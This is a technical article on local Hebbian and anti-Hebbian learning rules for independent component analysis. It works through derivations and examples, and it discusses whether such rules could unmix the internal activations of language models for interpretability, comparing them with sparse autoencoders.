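# Local Hebbian learning rules for independent component analysis, and their possible use on the internal activations of AI models

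## Background: sources, mixtures and local learning

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method for recovering hidden signals when only mixtures of them are available. The textbook example is a room with two people talking and two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with unknown weights, and the task is to recover each voice. ICA searches for outputs that are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the value of another. Researchers have used it to remove eye blinks and heartbeats from brain recordings, and to look for common factors behind the cash flow of shops in a chain.

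Most ICA software works on a stored batch of data. In a smaller literature, mainly in computational neuroscience, researchers have derived rules by which a network of simple neurons could do the same job as the data arrive. Each connection changes only in response to what happens at that connection. These rules build on the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that a connection between two nerve cells strengthens when one repeatedly helps to fire the other. The rules might also be applied to large language models, whose internal computations consist of long lists of numbers that people cannot read directly and that may be mixtures of simpler signals.

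### The mixing model and its ambiguities

ICA starts from the equation x = As, where s is a vector of hidden sources, x is the vector of observations, and A is the mixing matrix, whose entries set how strongly each source enters each observation. In the basic version, there are as many observations as sources and A is invertible. ICA learns an unmixing matrix W so that y = Wx recovers the sources. If A were known, W could be computed by inverting it, but ICA must estimate W using only samples of x and the assumption that the sources are independent. In the standard tutorial, *Independent Component Analysis*, Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) remark that it is perhaps surprising how much can be done with this assumption.

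ICA recovers sources only up to order, sign and scale. The observation x is a sum in which each source multiplies its own column of A. Doubling a source and halving its column leaves x unchanged, as does flipping the sign of both. The terms can also be added in any order, so the data don't determine which source comes first. By convention, each source has variance 1, which fixes the scale but not the sign.

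Gaussian sources cause a more serious problem. Two independent Gaussian sources of equal variance form a round cloud of points, whose density depends only on the distance from the centre. Rotating the cloud doesn't change this density, so the data contain no information about the rotation that mixed the sources. A single Gaussian source doesn't cause this problem, because once the directions of the non-Gaussian sources are known, only one direction remains for it. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) proves the general result, which goes back to Pierre Comon in 1994: if A is square and invertible, there is no noise, and at most one of the independent sources is Gaussian, then the only ambiguities are order, sign, scale and a constant offset. The offset disappears when every variable has mean zero.

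### A mixture of two sources

A small example shows where the difficulty lies. Take s₁ from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, and s₂ from a uniform distribution, which is flat between two limits. Give both mean 0 and variance 1, so that s₂ lies between −√3 and √3. Then mix them by a rotation of 45 degrees:

x₁ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

x₂ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

Both mixtures have variance 1. Their covariance is E[x₁x₂] = (E[s₁²] − E[s₂²])/2 = (1 − 1)/2 = 0, where E is the average over the distribution. The sources also have variance 1 and covariance 0, so variances and correlations alone cannot distinguish the mixtures from the sources.

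Yet they are strongly dependent. The difference x₂ − x₁ equals √2 times s₂, so its magnitude is at most √6, about 2.45. If x₁ = 10, then x₂ must lie between 7.55 and 12.45, whereas if x₁ = 0, it must lie between −2.45 and 2.45. The correlation is still zero because this positive association in the tails is cancelled by a negative one near the centre, where the uniform source dominates and pushes x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions. The dependence does show up in fourth-order averages. Independent variables would satisfy E[x₁²x₂²] = E[x₁²]E[x₂²] = 1, but here the value is (E[s₁⁴] − 2 + E[s₂⁴])/4 = (6 − 2 + 1.8)/4 = 1.45.

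Whitening is a linear transformation that makes data uncorrelated with unit variance, and most ICA methods begin with it. The two mixtures above are already white, and so is every rotation of them, because if x has covariance matrix I, then for any rotation Q the covariance matrix of Qx is QIQᵀ = I. Whitening therefore reduces the problem to finding a rotation, which requires information that correlations do not contain. Hyvärinen and Oja say that whitening solves half of the problem. In d dimensions, it reduces the number of unknowns from d² to d(d − 1)/2, which leaves one angle when d = 2 and 499,500 of the original million unknowns when d = 1,000.

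### Searching for non-Gaussian projections

Excess kurtosis is the simplest source of that information. For a variable y with mean 0 and variance 1 it is

kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3

Excess kurtosis is 0 for a Gaussian, 3 for a Laplace and −1.2 for a uniform distribution. Distributions with positive excess kurtosis are called super-Gaussian and typically have a sharp peak and heavy tails. Those with negative excess kurtosis are called sub-Gaussian and are typically flat.

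Suppose that an output y combines independent, unit-variance sources with weights z₁, z₂ and so on, whose squares add up to 1. Then kurt(y) is the sum of the terms zⱼ⁴ kurt(sⱼ). The fourth powers add up to less than 1 unless a single weight carries everything, so mixing pulls kurtosis towards the Gaussian value of zero. This is a cousin of the central limit theorem, by which sums of many independent variables tend towards a Gaussian. In the example, an output at angle θ from the Laplace source has excess kurtosis 3cos⁴θ − 1.2sin⁴θ:

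| Angle from the Laplace source | Excess kurtosis of the output |
|---|---|
| 0° (pure Laplace) | 3.00 |
| 30° | 1.61 |
| 45° (x₂ as observed) | 0.45 |
| 51.5° | 0.00 |
| 60° | −0.49 |
| 90° (pure uniform) | −1.20 |

The maximum and the minimum fall exactly on the two sources. The basic method is therefore to whiten the data and then rotate the projection until its distribution is as far from Gaussian as possible.

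Hyvärinen and Oja warn that a few extreme samples can dominate an estimate of kurtosis, because it averages fourth powers. Kurtosis can also be zero for a variable that is far from Gaussian. Forré gives the example of a variable that takes the value 0 with probability 2/3 and the values a and −a with probability 1/6 each. In theory, ICA can identify such a source, but a method that relies on kurtosis alone will not find it.

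FastICA, the standard algorithm, generalises the recipe. The user picks a contrast function G, and the algorithm measures non-Gaussianity by the squared gap between the average of G(y) and the average that a Gaussian variable would give. Choosing G(u) = u⁴ leads back to kurtosis. The choices log cosh u and −exp(−u²/2) grow more slowly, so outliers have less influence. Write g for the derivative of G (for log cosh u it is tanh u) and g′ for the derivative of g. One step for a weight vector w on whitened data is

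w⁺ = E[x g(wᵀx)] − E[g′(wᵀx)] w

after which the algorithm divides w⁺ by its length and repeats until the direction stops changing. The formula is an approximate version of Newton's method for finding an optimum.

The example shows how fast FastICA converges. With g(u) = u³, each step replaces the weight zⱼ on source j with kurt(sⱼ)zⱼ³, before rescaling. If the algorithm starts from the projection that reads off x₁, where both sources have equal weight, then after one step the uniform source has 0.4 times the weight of the Laplace source, ignoring signs. After two steps the ratio is 0.0256, and after three it is below 0.00001. (A start more than about 58 degrees from the Laplace source would have ended at the uniform one instead.) These figures assume exact averages. On real samples the algorithm usually needs five to ten iterations, according to *One-unit Learning Rules for Independent Component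 Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 1996), which introduced the kurtosis version. To find several sources, FastICA runs several weight vectors and makes their outputs uncorrelated after every step, since otherwise they could all converge to the same source.

In practice, each E in the update is an average over stored data (about 1,000 samples, as suggested in the 1996 paper). The step that keeps the outputs uncorrelated also needs all the weight vectors at once. For these reasons FastICA would be a poor model of a neuron, although it is fast.

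### Online and local rules

*A Normative and Biologically Plausible Algorithm for Independent Component Analysis* (Bahroun, Chklovskii and Sengupta, 2021) sets out requirements for a biologically plausible ICA network. The network must work online, which means that samples arrive one at a time and it computes its output for each without storing any significant fraction of the data. Its learning must also be local, so each connection may change using only the activity of the two neurons it joins and signals present in the space around it.

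The last clause permits a global signal, a single number that reaches every connection alike. Bahroun and colleagues suggest that chemicals such as neuromodulators or nitric oxide could carry it. The error-gated Hebbian rule depends on such a signal. A number computed from all the outputs is arguably not local in the strict sense, but sending one shared number to every connection requires far less communication than sending each connection a separate message from every neuron.

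Many well-known neural ICA rules meet the first requirement and fail the second. A common one changes W after each sample by η[I + g(y)yᵀ]W, where η is a small step size and g now depends on the distribution assumed for the sources. Written out for the connection from input j to output i, the change is

ΔWᵢⱼ = η[Wᵢⱼ + g(yᵢ) Σₖ yₖWₖⱼ]

The sum runs over all the outputs. To update one connection, the network would have to send it the activity of every other output neuron and the strength of every other connection from the same input. A computer can look up these values easily, but a synapse has no obvious way to receive them.

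The simplest Hebbian update is local beyond dispute. A neuron with inputs xⱼ, weights wⱼ and output y = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ changes each weight by

Δwⱼ = ηyxⱼ

so that a connection strengthens when both its ends are active together. Left alone, this rule is unstable. On average it changes w by ηCw, where C is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and that always lengthens w, without limit. The Finnish computer scientist Erkki Oja stabilised it by adding a decay term:

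Δwⱼ = ηy(xⱼ − ywⱼ)

The decay grows with the square of the output, which keeps the length of w close to 1. The direction of w converges to the first principal component, the direction along which the inputs vary most.

Oja's rule finds structure only in correlations. On white data the covariance matrix C is the identity, so the average change becomes η(1 − |w|²)w, which affects only the length of w, and the direction of w drifts at random. A Hebbian rule for ICA therefore needs a nonlinearity. For a source of positive kurtosis, Hyvärinen and Oja replace the neuron's output y with its cube in the Hebbian term and subtract a decay term. For a source of negative kurtosis, the cubic term changes sign. They report a proof that the output converges to one of the sources, provided that a source with kurtosis of the right sign exists. They note that online learning adapts faster when the data change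 over time, but converges slowly and is sensitive to the step size.

An anti-Hebbian update reverses Hebb's rule by weakening a connection, or increasing inhibition, when the two neurons it joins are active together. In *Why do similarity matching objectives lead to Hebbian/anti-Hebbian networks?* (2017), a Hebbian weight follows the correlation between the two neurons it joins, and an anti-Hebbian weight follows minus that correlation. Networks with several outputs commonly use both. In the notation of *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019), Hebbian weights W carry the input forward, while lateral anti-Hebbian weights −M connect the output neurons to each other. If two outputs keep firing together, the inhibition between them grows until they no longer do. This lateral inhibition can replace FastICA's decorrelation step with a local update, and the similarity-matching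 network of Bahroun and colleagues uses it.

### What there is to unmix in a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called an activation. Layers pass information through the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, it equals the token's initial vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write out this sum in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research.

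Reading these vectors one number, or "neuron", at a time works badly. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. We have even less reason to expect readable coordinates in the residual stream, because no operation there singles out the individual axes, so a meaningful direction could point anywhere. Reading the stream is therefore much like working with whitened data when the rotation still has to be found.

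The usual explanation for such mixed neurons is superposition, in which the model stores more features than an activation has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles and so overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models. Mixed neurons can also arise when there are enough dimensions for every feature, so finding them does not prove superposition.

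Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the main tool that researchers have built on this picture. An SAE is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation x of dimension d into a much longer vector h, of dimension m, by a linear map followed by setting all negative values to zero. Its decoder then forms an estimate x̂ as a weighted sum of m dictionary directions, with the entries of h as weights. Training minimises

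‖x − x̂‖² + α Σᵢ|hᵢ|

in which the first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises activity in h. A larger α gives fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction. The resulting features are often far easier to interpret than neurons. Shu and colleagues mention one from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to sycophantic praise, such as "a generous and gracious man".

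ICA and SAEs both treat an activation as a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by a strength that varies from token to token. In the equation x = As, x is the activation, the columns of A are the directions and s contains the strengths. SAEs also assume that few strengths are non-zero at once and allow many more directions than dimensions, while classical ICA assumes that the strengths are independent and that there are no more directions than dimensions.

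Sparsity itself should help ICA. By Forré's formula, a source that is zero on 99% of tokens and otherwise equals a or −a with equal chance has an excess kurtosis of 97, compared with 3 for a Laplace source. If a model's features are that sparse, they are strongly non-Gaussian, which suits ICA.

A model's activations may not be a mixture of independent sources that an online, local rule can recover. Superposition would be the most direct obstacle, because if there are many more sources than dimensions, no square matrix W can separate them all, whichever rule trains it. Independence is also doubtful, since features for legal prose and Latin phrases are probably active together more often than chance would predict. Barez and colleagues raise both concerns. They add that early attempts with ICA showed no gain in interpretability over SAEs, but that Liu and Han reached performance comparable to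 SAEs in 2026 and attributed the earlier results to ICA implementations poorly suited to the scale and statistics of activations.

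## Derivations: Hebbian rules gated by one global signal

The best-known neural rules for ICA date from the 1990s. They work online, but in a network with several outputs, each rule contains a term that a connection cannot compute from the activity at its two ends. The later error-gated Hebbian rule replaces that term with a single number sent to every connection.

### Three online rules that are not local

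Bell and Sejnowski, in *A Non-linear Information Maximisation Algorithm that Performs Blind Separation*, derived ICA from an argument about information. Their network passes each output yᵢ through the squashing function zᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−yᵢ)), which lies between 0 and 1, and adjusts W to maximise the joint entropy of the results. Entropy is highest when the values spread evenly over their range and the outputs do not duplicate one another, so maximising it tends to make the outputs independent. For one sample, the gradient gives

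ΔW = η[(Wᵀ)⁻¹ + (1 − 2z)xᵀ]

The product (1 − 2z)xᵀ is local. It is also anti-Hebbian, because 1 − 2zᵢ is negative whenever yᵢ is positive. By itself it would shrink all the weights to zero. The inverse (Wᵀ)⁻¹ counteracts the shrinking and keeps the outputs different. When two outputs have similar weights, the determinant of W is close to zero, so the entries of the inverse become large and the update pushes the weights apart.

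But the inverse also makes the rule non-local. With two inputs and two outputs, its entry for the connection from input 1 to output 1 is

W₂₂ / (W₁₁W₂₂ − W₁₂W₂₁)

The correct change to that connection depends on the strength of the connection from input 2 to output 2, which has a different input and a different output. With 1,000 inputs and outputs, the numerator becomes the determinant of a 999 × 999 matrix. The rule works well on a computer. Bell and Sejnowski used it to separate five mixed speech recordings. After about 500,000 samples, an average of 95% of each output came from a single recording.

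The squashing function amounts to a guess about how the sources are distributed. Write p₀ for the guessed density, or prior, and define

g(y) = −d log p₀(y)/dy

The rule then becomes ΔW = η[(Wᵀ)⁻¹ − g(y)xᵀ]. The squashing function above corresponds to g(y) = tanh(y/2).

Amari, Cichocki and Yang, in *A New Learning Algorithm for Blind Signal Separation*, removed the inverse by multiplying the gradient on the right by WᵀW:

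ΔW = η[I − g(y)yᵀ]W

This is the common online rule from the background section, where g had the opposite sign. Multiplying both sides by A shows that the matrix K = WA, which maps sources to outputs, changes by η[I − g(y)yᵀ]K. Since y = Ks, the mixing matrix no longer appears. The rule's main advantage is therefore that two nearly identical mixtures are no harder to separate than two very different ones, if K starts from the same place. Forré shows that the extra factor makes the update the exact gradient under a suitable measure of distance between matrices. He also proves that, with a correct prior, the separating solutions are locally stable exactly when the sources are identifiable. The rule is still non-local, because the update for Wᵢⱼ contains the sum Σₖ yₖWₖⱼ over all the outputs.

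The same sum appears when Oja's rule has several outputs. His subspace rule, which finds the space spanned by the leading principal components, is

ΔWᵢⱼ = ηyᵢ(xⱼ − Σₖ yₖWₖⱼ)

and the nonlinear Oja rule, which performs ICA, puts each output through a nonlinear function φ:

ΔWᵢⱼ = ηφ(yᵢ)(xⱼ − Σₖ φ(yₖ)Wₖⱼ)

The rule is local with a single output, because the sum then contains only that neuron's own activity and weight, but with more outputs it is non-local for the same reason as Amari's rule. Bahroun and colleagues list the rule's two drawbacks as this non-locality and the requirement that the inputs already be white.

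A single neuron can learn a source of negative kurtosis with Hyvarinen and Oja's rule Δw = ηx(c₁y − c₂y³), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. This rule is local and needs no whitening. Making several neurons settle on different sources is harder. On a computer, the sums Σₖ yₖWₖⱼ for all j form the vector Wᵀy, which takes about as much computation as the outputs. Non-locality is therefore a much more serious problem for a brain, or for a chip with limited wiring, than for ordinary hardware.

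### Gating a Hebbian update by total surprise

Isomura and Toyoizumi (2016), in *A Local Learning Rule for Independent Component Analysis*, chose a different quantity to minimise. The surprise of an output value is −log p₀(yᵢ), which is high for values that the prior makes unlikely. Adding this up over the outputs gives the total surprise

E(y) = −Σᵢ log p₀(yᵢ)

The letter E now stands for surprise, so angle brackets ⟨ ⟩ will denote averages. The cost is half the mean squared distance between total surprise and a constant E₀:

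L = ½⟨(E(y) − E₀)²⟩

The gradient takes two steps. Since yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ, a small change in Wᵢⱼ affects only output i, and the chain rule gives ∂E/∂Wᵢⱼ = g(yᵢ)xⱼ. Differentiating the square then gives

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = ⟨(E(y) − E₀)g(yᵢ)xⱼ⟩

Moving against this gradient, one sample at a time, yields the error-gated Hebbian rule:

ΔWᵢⱼ = η(E₀ − E(y))g(yᵢ)xⱼ

The product g(yᵢ)xⱼ depends only on the two neurons that the connection joins. The factor E₀ − E(y) is the same for every connection, so it can serve as a global signal. Learning is Hebbian when total surprise, E(y), is below E₀, and anti-Hebbian when it is above E₀, because the factor changes sign. Isomura and Toyoizumi point out that a circuit with N outputs needs only 2N fixed connections to collect and distribute this signal, while rules based on lateral inhibition need N × N connections. For 1,000 outputs, that is 2,000 connections instead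 of a million.

E₀ keeps the weights from collapsing to zero, as the matrix inverse does in Bell and Sejnowski's rule, so this rule needs no inverse. If all the weights shrank to zero, every output would be zero and total surprise would be −N log p₀(0), its lowest possible value for priors that peak at zero. As long as E₀ is higher than this value, learning is Hebbian for small outputs and the weights grow again.

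To see why the cost favours independence, split it into two parts:

L = ½Var(E) + ½(⟨E⟩ − E₀)²

The squared difference between ⟨E⟩ and E₀ mainly sets the scale of the outputs. The variance of E is the sum of the variances of the individual surprises, plus twice the covariance of each pair. If two outputs respond to the same source, a large value of that source makes both surprising at once, so their surprises have a positive covariance. This covariance is zero if the outputs are independent. This does not prove that separation minimises L, because mixing also changes the individual variances, but a case with two Laplace sources can be worked out exactly.

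### Two Laplace sources

For a Laplace distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, p₀(y) = exp(−√2|y|)/√2. With two outputs,

E(y) = √2(|y₁| + |y₂|) + log 2

and g(yᵢ) is √2 times the sign of yᵢ.

The right E₀ is the one for which learning stops, on average, once y = s. This requires ⟨(E₀ − E(s))g(sᵢ)sᵢ⟩ = 0 for each source. (The average update for i ≠ j vanishes anyway, because the sources are independent and symmetric about zero.) Integration by parts gives ⟨g(s)s⟩ = 1 for any smooth enough density. Applied again to a source's own surprise h(s) = −log p₀(s), it gives ⟨h(s)g(s)s⟩ = ⟨h(s)⟩ + 1. The surprise of each other source is independent of sᵢ, so it simply contributes its mean. Adding these up,

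E₀ = ⟨E(s)⟩ + 1

For a unit-variance Laplace source, √2|s| has mean 1, so ⟨E(s)⟩ = 2 + log 2 and E₀ = 3 + log 2. The constant log 2 cancels in the global factor:

E₀ − E(y) = 3 − √2(|y₁| + |y₂|)

Learning is therefore Hebbian when √2(|y₁| + |y₂|) is below 3 and anti-Hebbian when it is above 3. The table shows one update of each kind, with η = 0.01 and a starting W = I, so that y = x.

| Quantity | Low-surprise sample | High-surprise sample |
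|---|---|---|
| Inputs x₁, x₂ | 0.4, −0.3 | 2.0, 1.0 |
| √2 times the summed magnitudes of the outputs | 0.99 | 4.24 |
| Global factor | 2.01 | −1.24 |
| g(y₁), g(y₂) | 1.41, −1.41 | 1.41, 1.41 |
| Change in W₁₁, W₁₂ | 0.0114, −0.0085 | −0.0351, −0.0176 |
| Change in W₂₁, W₂₂ | −0.0114, 0.0085 | −0.0351, −0.0176 |
| Outputs for the same x afterwards | 0.407, −0.307 | 1.912, 0.912 |

The Hebbian update slightly strengthens the response to a sample whose total is below 3, and the anti-Hebbian update weakens the response to one whose total is above 3. Both bring the total closer to 3. Individual samples change the weights even when the network has separated the sources perfectly. The sum of √2|s| over two independent sources exceeds 3 with probability 4e⁻³, so about 20% of samples still trigger anti-Hebbian learning. In such a network, these updates and the Hebbian ones cancel on average.

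When the outputs are separated, each has a surprise with variance 1 and the covariance is zero, so Var(E) = 2 and L = 1.50. When the outputs mix the two sources at 45 degrees, each is closer to Gaussian, and the variance of its surprise falls to 0.875. But the two outputs tend to be large together, so the covariance of their surprises adds 0.75, which brings Var(E) to 2.5. The mean total surprise also drops, giving L = 1.64, or 1.61 with the best rescaling. Separation therefore lowers L by removing the covariance, but only by about 7% compared with the rescaled mixture.

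With N Laplace sources, the threshold of 3 becomes N + 1. At the solution, the global factor has mean 1 and standard deviation √N, which is about 32 for 1,000 outputs. Nearly all of that variation comes from outputs other than the one whose weights are changing. Averaging it out requires small steps and many samples, which is one disadvantage of replacing detailed feedback with a single number.

### Guarantees and assumptions

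Isomura and Toyoizumi prove that the separating solutions are equilibria of the rule and give the exact condition for them to be stable, meaning that a slightly disturbed network returns to the solution. For sources with density proportional to exp(−b|s|ᵃ), the condition comes down to

⟨s²⟩⟨g(s)²⟩ > 1

This family includes the Laplace (a = 1) and the Gaussian (a = 2), and it approaches the uniform distribution as a grows. The product is 2 for a Laplace source and exactly 1 for a Gaussian, because no rule can recover the rotation of Gaussian sources. Isomura and Toyoizumi report that it was never below 1 in their numerical checks. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality because ⟨sg(s)⟩ = 1, with equality only when g is proportional to s, which is the Gaussian case. So the separating solutions are stable for every non-Gaussian member of the family.

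Near a solution, the curvature of the cost matches that of Amari's rule except for one additional positive term, which makes the error-gated rule slightly more stable. A network that starts far from a solution could still settle at a false one if other stable equilibria exist. The proof that there are none covers only nearly Gaussian sources. For Laplace and uniform sources, the only evidence is from simulations, which produced no false solutions.

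That gap matters for language models because a feature active on 1% of tokens could have an excess kurtosis near 97, as in the background section's example. Laplace and uniform sources are much closer to the Gaussian value of zero. Neither the proof nor the simulations with those sources show that the rule would find a feature this far from Gaussian from an arbitrary start.

The proofs also assume that all the sources have the same distribution, so they do not cover the earlier mixture of a Laplace and a uniform source, or a set of features that differ in how often they are active. Bahroun and colleagues criticise this assumption, noting that identically distributed sources give the cost several equivalent optima. They also call the approach only partly normative, because the network and its error-computing neuron were chosen by hand instead of derived from an optimisation problem.

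Under a Laplace prior, separation is still an equilibrium for symmetric sources with differently shaped distributions, because each output can settle at its own scale. The scales must make the ratio of the variance of |yᵢ| to its mean the same for all outputs. But the stability condition above no longer applies, so the network might not stay at that equilibrium.

The rule is less sensitive to the prior. A wrong E₀ mostly changes the scale of the outputs. With two Laplace sources, for example, a threshold of 6 instead of 3 doubles them. Isomura and Toyoizumi found in simulations that the shape of p₀ matters mainly in whether it is super-Gaussian or sub-Gaussian. A super-Gaussian prior is presumably the right choice for sparse features.

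A network with more neurons than sources also provably has a stable solution in which several neurons represent each source, so the user need not know the number of sources in advance. None of these results cover superposition, where there are more sources than inputs.

### Extensions to fewer outputs and changing mixtures

For high-dimensional data, one might want only a few outputs. Isomura and Toyoizumi (2018), in *Error-Gated Hebbian Rule*, extended the rule so that it can also perform principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. Define F(x) = ½(|x|² − ⟨|x|²⟩), the amount by which the squared length of the input departs from its average, and F(y) likewise for the output. The update is

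ΔW = η[(1 − β)(E₀ − E(y))g(y)xᵀ + β(F(x) − F(y))yxᵀ]

where β, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of PCA. The ICA part is almost the original rule. The difference is that E₀ is now 1 + ⟨E(y)⟩, which the network can estimate from its own outputs, without knowing the average surprise of the true sources.

The PCA part compares the input with the output. If an input is unusually large but the output is not, the outputs are missing some of the variation, and a positive factor strengthens their response. When the inputs are Gaussian, the average PCA update equals Oja's subspace rule multiplied by the input covariance matrix C:

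WC(I − WᵀW)C

Yamada (2026), in *A Frame-Theoretic Criterion for Three-Factor Learning Rules*, derives the global factor from Oja's rule, whereas the 2018 paper had proposed it without a derivation. The matrix ½(I − WᵀW) measures how far W is from preserving every direction of the input, and xxᵀ − C measures how far one sample departs from the average. The sum of their entry-by-entry products is exactly F(x) − F(y). For Gaussian inputs, fourth-order averages reduce to products of covariances, so the average gated Hebbian update becomes Oja's. Non-Gaussian inputs add further fourth-order terms, and Yamada leaves the corrected factor to future work.

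One result in the 2018 analysis is less encouraging for sparse data. Isomura and Toyoizumi consider a network with fewer outputs than sources and β = 0. For source densities of the form exp(−b|s|ᵃ), they show that a solution in which each output carries one source is stable only if a > 2, which means the extracted sources must be sub-Gaussian. Such a solution is therefore not stable for Laplace sources, which have a = 1.

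To see why, suppose a second source leaks slightly into output i, making it sᵢ + εsⱼ. Let sⱼ have unit variance and no output of its own, and let the inputs be white. To first order in ε, the average update changes ε at a rate −ε Cov(h(sᵢ), g′(sᵢ)), where h is again the surprise and g′ is the slope of g. For a Laplace prior, g jumps from −√2 to √2 at zero and is flat elsewhere. It is therefore most sensitive to the leak when the output is near zero, where surprise is lowest and learning is Hebbian. The covariance is −2, so the leak grows. For a sub-Gaussian prior, g is steeper at large values, where surprise is high, so the leak shrinks.

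If sⱼ has its own output, large values of sⱼ raise the total surprise and push the global factor towards anti-Hebbian learning. This adds 4 to the covariance of −2, which is enough to make the separated Laplace solution stable. The global signal therefore prevents a source from leaking into other outputs only if that source contributes to the signal.

This is a reason not to use a few error-gated neurons to pick out a few sparse features from language-model activations. A positive β can help if the wanted sources have large enough variance, but the authors say minor super-Gaussian sources may require an additional mechanism. Using as many outputs as dimensions avoids the problem only if there are no more sources than dimensions. Under superposition there are more, so some sources would have no output of their own. Similar leaks seem likely then, although the 2018 analysis does not include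 that case.

*Multi-context blind source separation by error-gated Hebbian rule* (Isomura and Toyoizumi, 2019) applies the original update to inputs whose mixing matrix changes with context, so that x = A⁽ᵏ⁾s in context k. A single W can separate the sources in all C contexts if the columns of all the mixing matrices together are linearly independent. This requires at least C times as many inputs as sources, so 4,000 inputs could accommodate at most 40 unrelated mixtures of 100 sources. When there are more inputs than sources, many matrices W solve any one context equally well. Alternating between contexts moves W towards a matrix that solves all of them, and the network can then return to an earlier context without relearning it.

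If the mixtures have a common part, the requirement is weaker. For A(t) = A⁽⁰⁾ + A⁽¹⁾R(t), where only R changes over time, W can learn to invert A⁽⁰⁾ and ignore A⁽¹⁾ if the columns of A⁽⁰⁾ and A⁽¹⁾ are linearly independent and R changes slowly compared with the sources. This might be useful for a model whose features change direction somewhat between kinds of text, but it would need spare dimensions, which superposition may already have filled.

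### Separating sources by their timing

Shuffling the samples would not change what the rules above converge to. *An online Hebbian learning rule that performs Independent Component Analysis* (Clopath, Longtin and Gerstner, 2007) instead uses the order of the samples and ignores the shape of the distributions. It assumes that each source is correlated with its own past, and that different sources are uncorrelated at every delay.

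Write Λᵢ(τ) = ⟨sᵢ(t)sᵢ(t + τ)⟩ for the autocorrelation of source i at delay τ, and aᵢ for column i of the mixing matrix. If a neuron's output y is exactly source i, then

⟨y(t)x(t + τ)⟩ = Λᵢ(τ)aᵢ

A different delay changes the length of this vector but not its line of direction. If y is a mixture of sources with different autocorrelations, the direction changes too. The rule compares two delays, τ₁ and τ₂, and adjusts the weights until the vectors line up:

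Δw = γ[y(t)x(t + τ₁) − λy(t)x(t + τ₂)]

Here γ is the step size, and λ = ⟨y(t)y(t + τ₁)⟩ / ⟨y(t)y(t + τ₂)⟩ makes the two terms cancel on average once y is a single source. The neuron estimates λ from running averages of its own output. Each connection needs only its own input, the neuron's output, λ, and a short memory to cover the delays. The rule does not need white inputs, a prior or a global signal.

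The source a neuron finds depends on the sources' autocorrelations. Suppose τ₂ = 0 and two unit-variance sources have autocorrelations of 0.9 and 0.5 at τ₁. If the neuron carries the 0.9 source with a small leak from the other, the leak shrinks at a rate of 0.4γ. If it carries the 0.5 source, a small leak from the 0.9 source grows at the same rate. Only the source with the highest autocorrelation is stable when γ is positive, and only the one with the lowest is stable when γ is negative. Neurons with different delays can therefore find different sources without inhibiting one another.

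Clopath and colleagues tested 60 such neurons on nine mixed sounds, using delays between 1 and 30 milliseconds. Fifty-two recovered a single sound, and eight recovered mixtures of two. The mixtures occurred at delays where the highest autocorrelations were nearly equal. The rule also separated Gaussian sources with different time constants, which methods that use only the distribution of individual samples cannot do.

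In a language model, token position would take the place of time. A feature for the language of a passage probably stays active over many tokens, while one for commas does not, so their autocorrelations should differ. The method would be hard to scale to many features, because for each pair of delays the rule can stably find at most two sources, those with the highest and lowest ratios Λᵢ(τ₁)/Λᵢ(τ₂). Finding 1,000 features would take at least 500 pairs of delays, and every feature would have to rank first or last for at least one of them.

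## Derivations: anti-Hebbian inhibition between output neurons

The error-gated Hebbian rule keeps output neurons from all learning the same source by sending them all the same number. Lateral inhibition does this more directly, through a connection between each pair of output neurons. Some such mechanism is necessary, as Bahroun and colleagues illustrate with the Bienenstock–Cooper–Munro rule, an older local rule that favours non-Gaussian outputs. Without inhibition between them, several neurons that follow this rule end up responding to the same dominant feature.

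### Földiák's and Linsker's local rules

The neuroscientist Peter Földiák combined Hebbian input connections with anti-Hebbian lateral ones in *Forming sparse representations by local anti-Hebbian learning* (1990). Gerhard, Savin and Triesch (2009), in *A robust biologically plausible implementation of ICA-like learning*, use a similar network. If Uᵢⱼ is the strength with which neuron j inhibits neuron i, their lateral rule is

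ΔUᵢⱼ = η(yᵢyⱼ − μ²)

The outputs lie between 0 and 1, and μ is a target for their average activity. Suppose μ = 0.05 and two neurons respond identically, each fully active 5% of the time and otherwise silent. The average of yᵢyⱼ is then 0.05, which is twenty times μ², so the inhibition between them grows. It keeps growing until at least one of them responds less to the shared signal. Other inputs can then shape that neuron's connections. Learning stops when ⟨yᵢyⱼ⟩ = μ² = ⟨yᵢ⟩⟨yⱼ⟩, so the outputs are then uncorrelated.

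The input connections follow ΔWᵢⱼ = η(yᵢ − μ)(xⱼ − Wᵢⱼ). Each neuron also adjusts its own gain and threshold to bring its output distribution closer to an exponential. This drives the neuron towards strongly non-Gaussian outputs, while the lateral connections keep the neurons different from each other.

As Gerhard and colleagues acknowledge, uncorrelated outputs need not be independent. The squashing function in their neurons helps by making the lateral rule sensitive to higher-order averages. In the 45-degree mixture of a Laplace and a uniform source, for example, ⟨x₁³x₂⟩ = (6 − 1.8)/4 = 1.05. But if both sources were Laplace, this average would be (6 − 6)/4 = 0, even though each output would still be an equal mixture of the two. A network that only brings such averages to zero could therefore stop learning while its outputs are still mixed.

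Ralph Linsker took a different route in *A local learning rule that enables information maximization for arbitrary input distributions* (1997). His network pursues the same objective as Bell and Sejnowski's, whose update contains the non-local inverse (Wᵀ)⁻¹. Lateral connections can supply this inverse. Let u = Wx be the linear outputs, C the covariance matrix of the inputs and Q = ⟨uuᵀ⟩ = WCWᵀ that of the outputs. Then

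Q⁻¹⟨uxᵀ⟩ = (WCWᵀ)⁻¹WC = (Wᵀ)⁻¹

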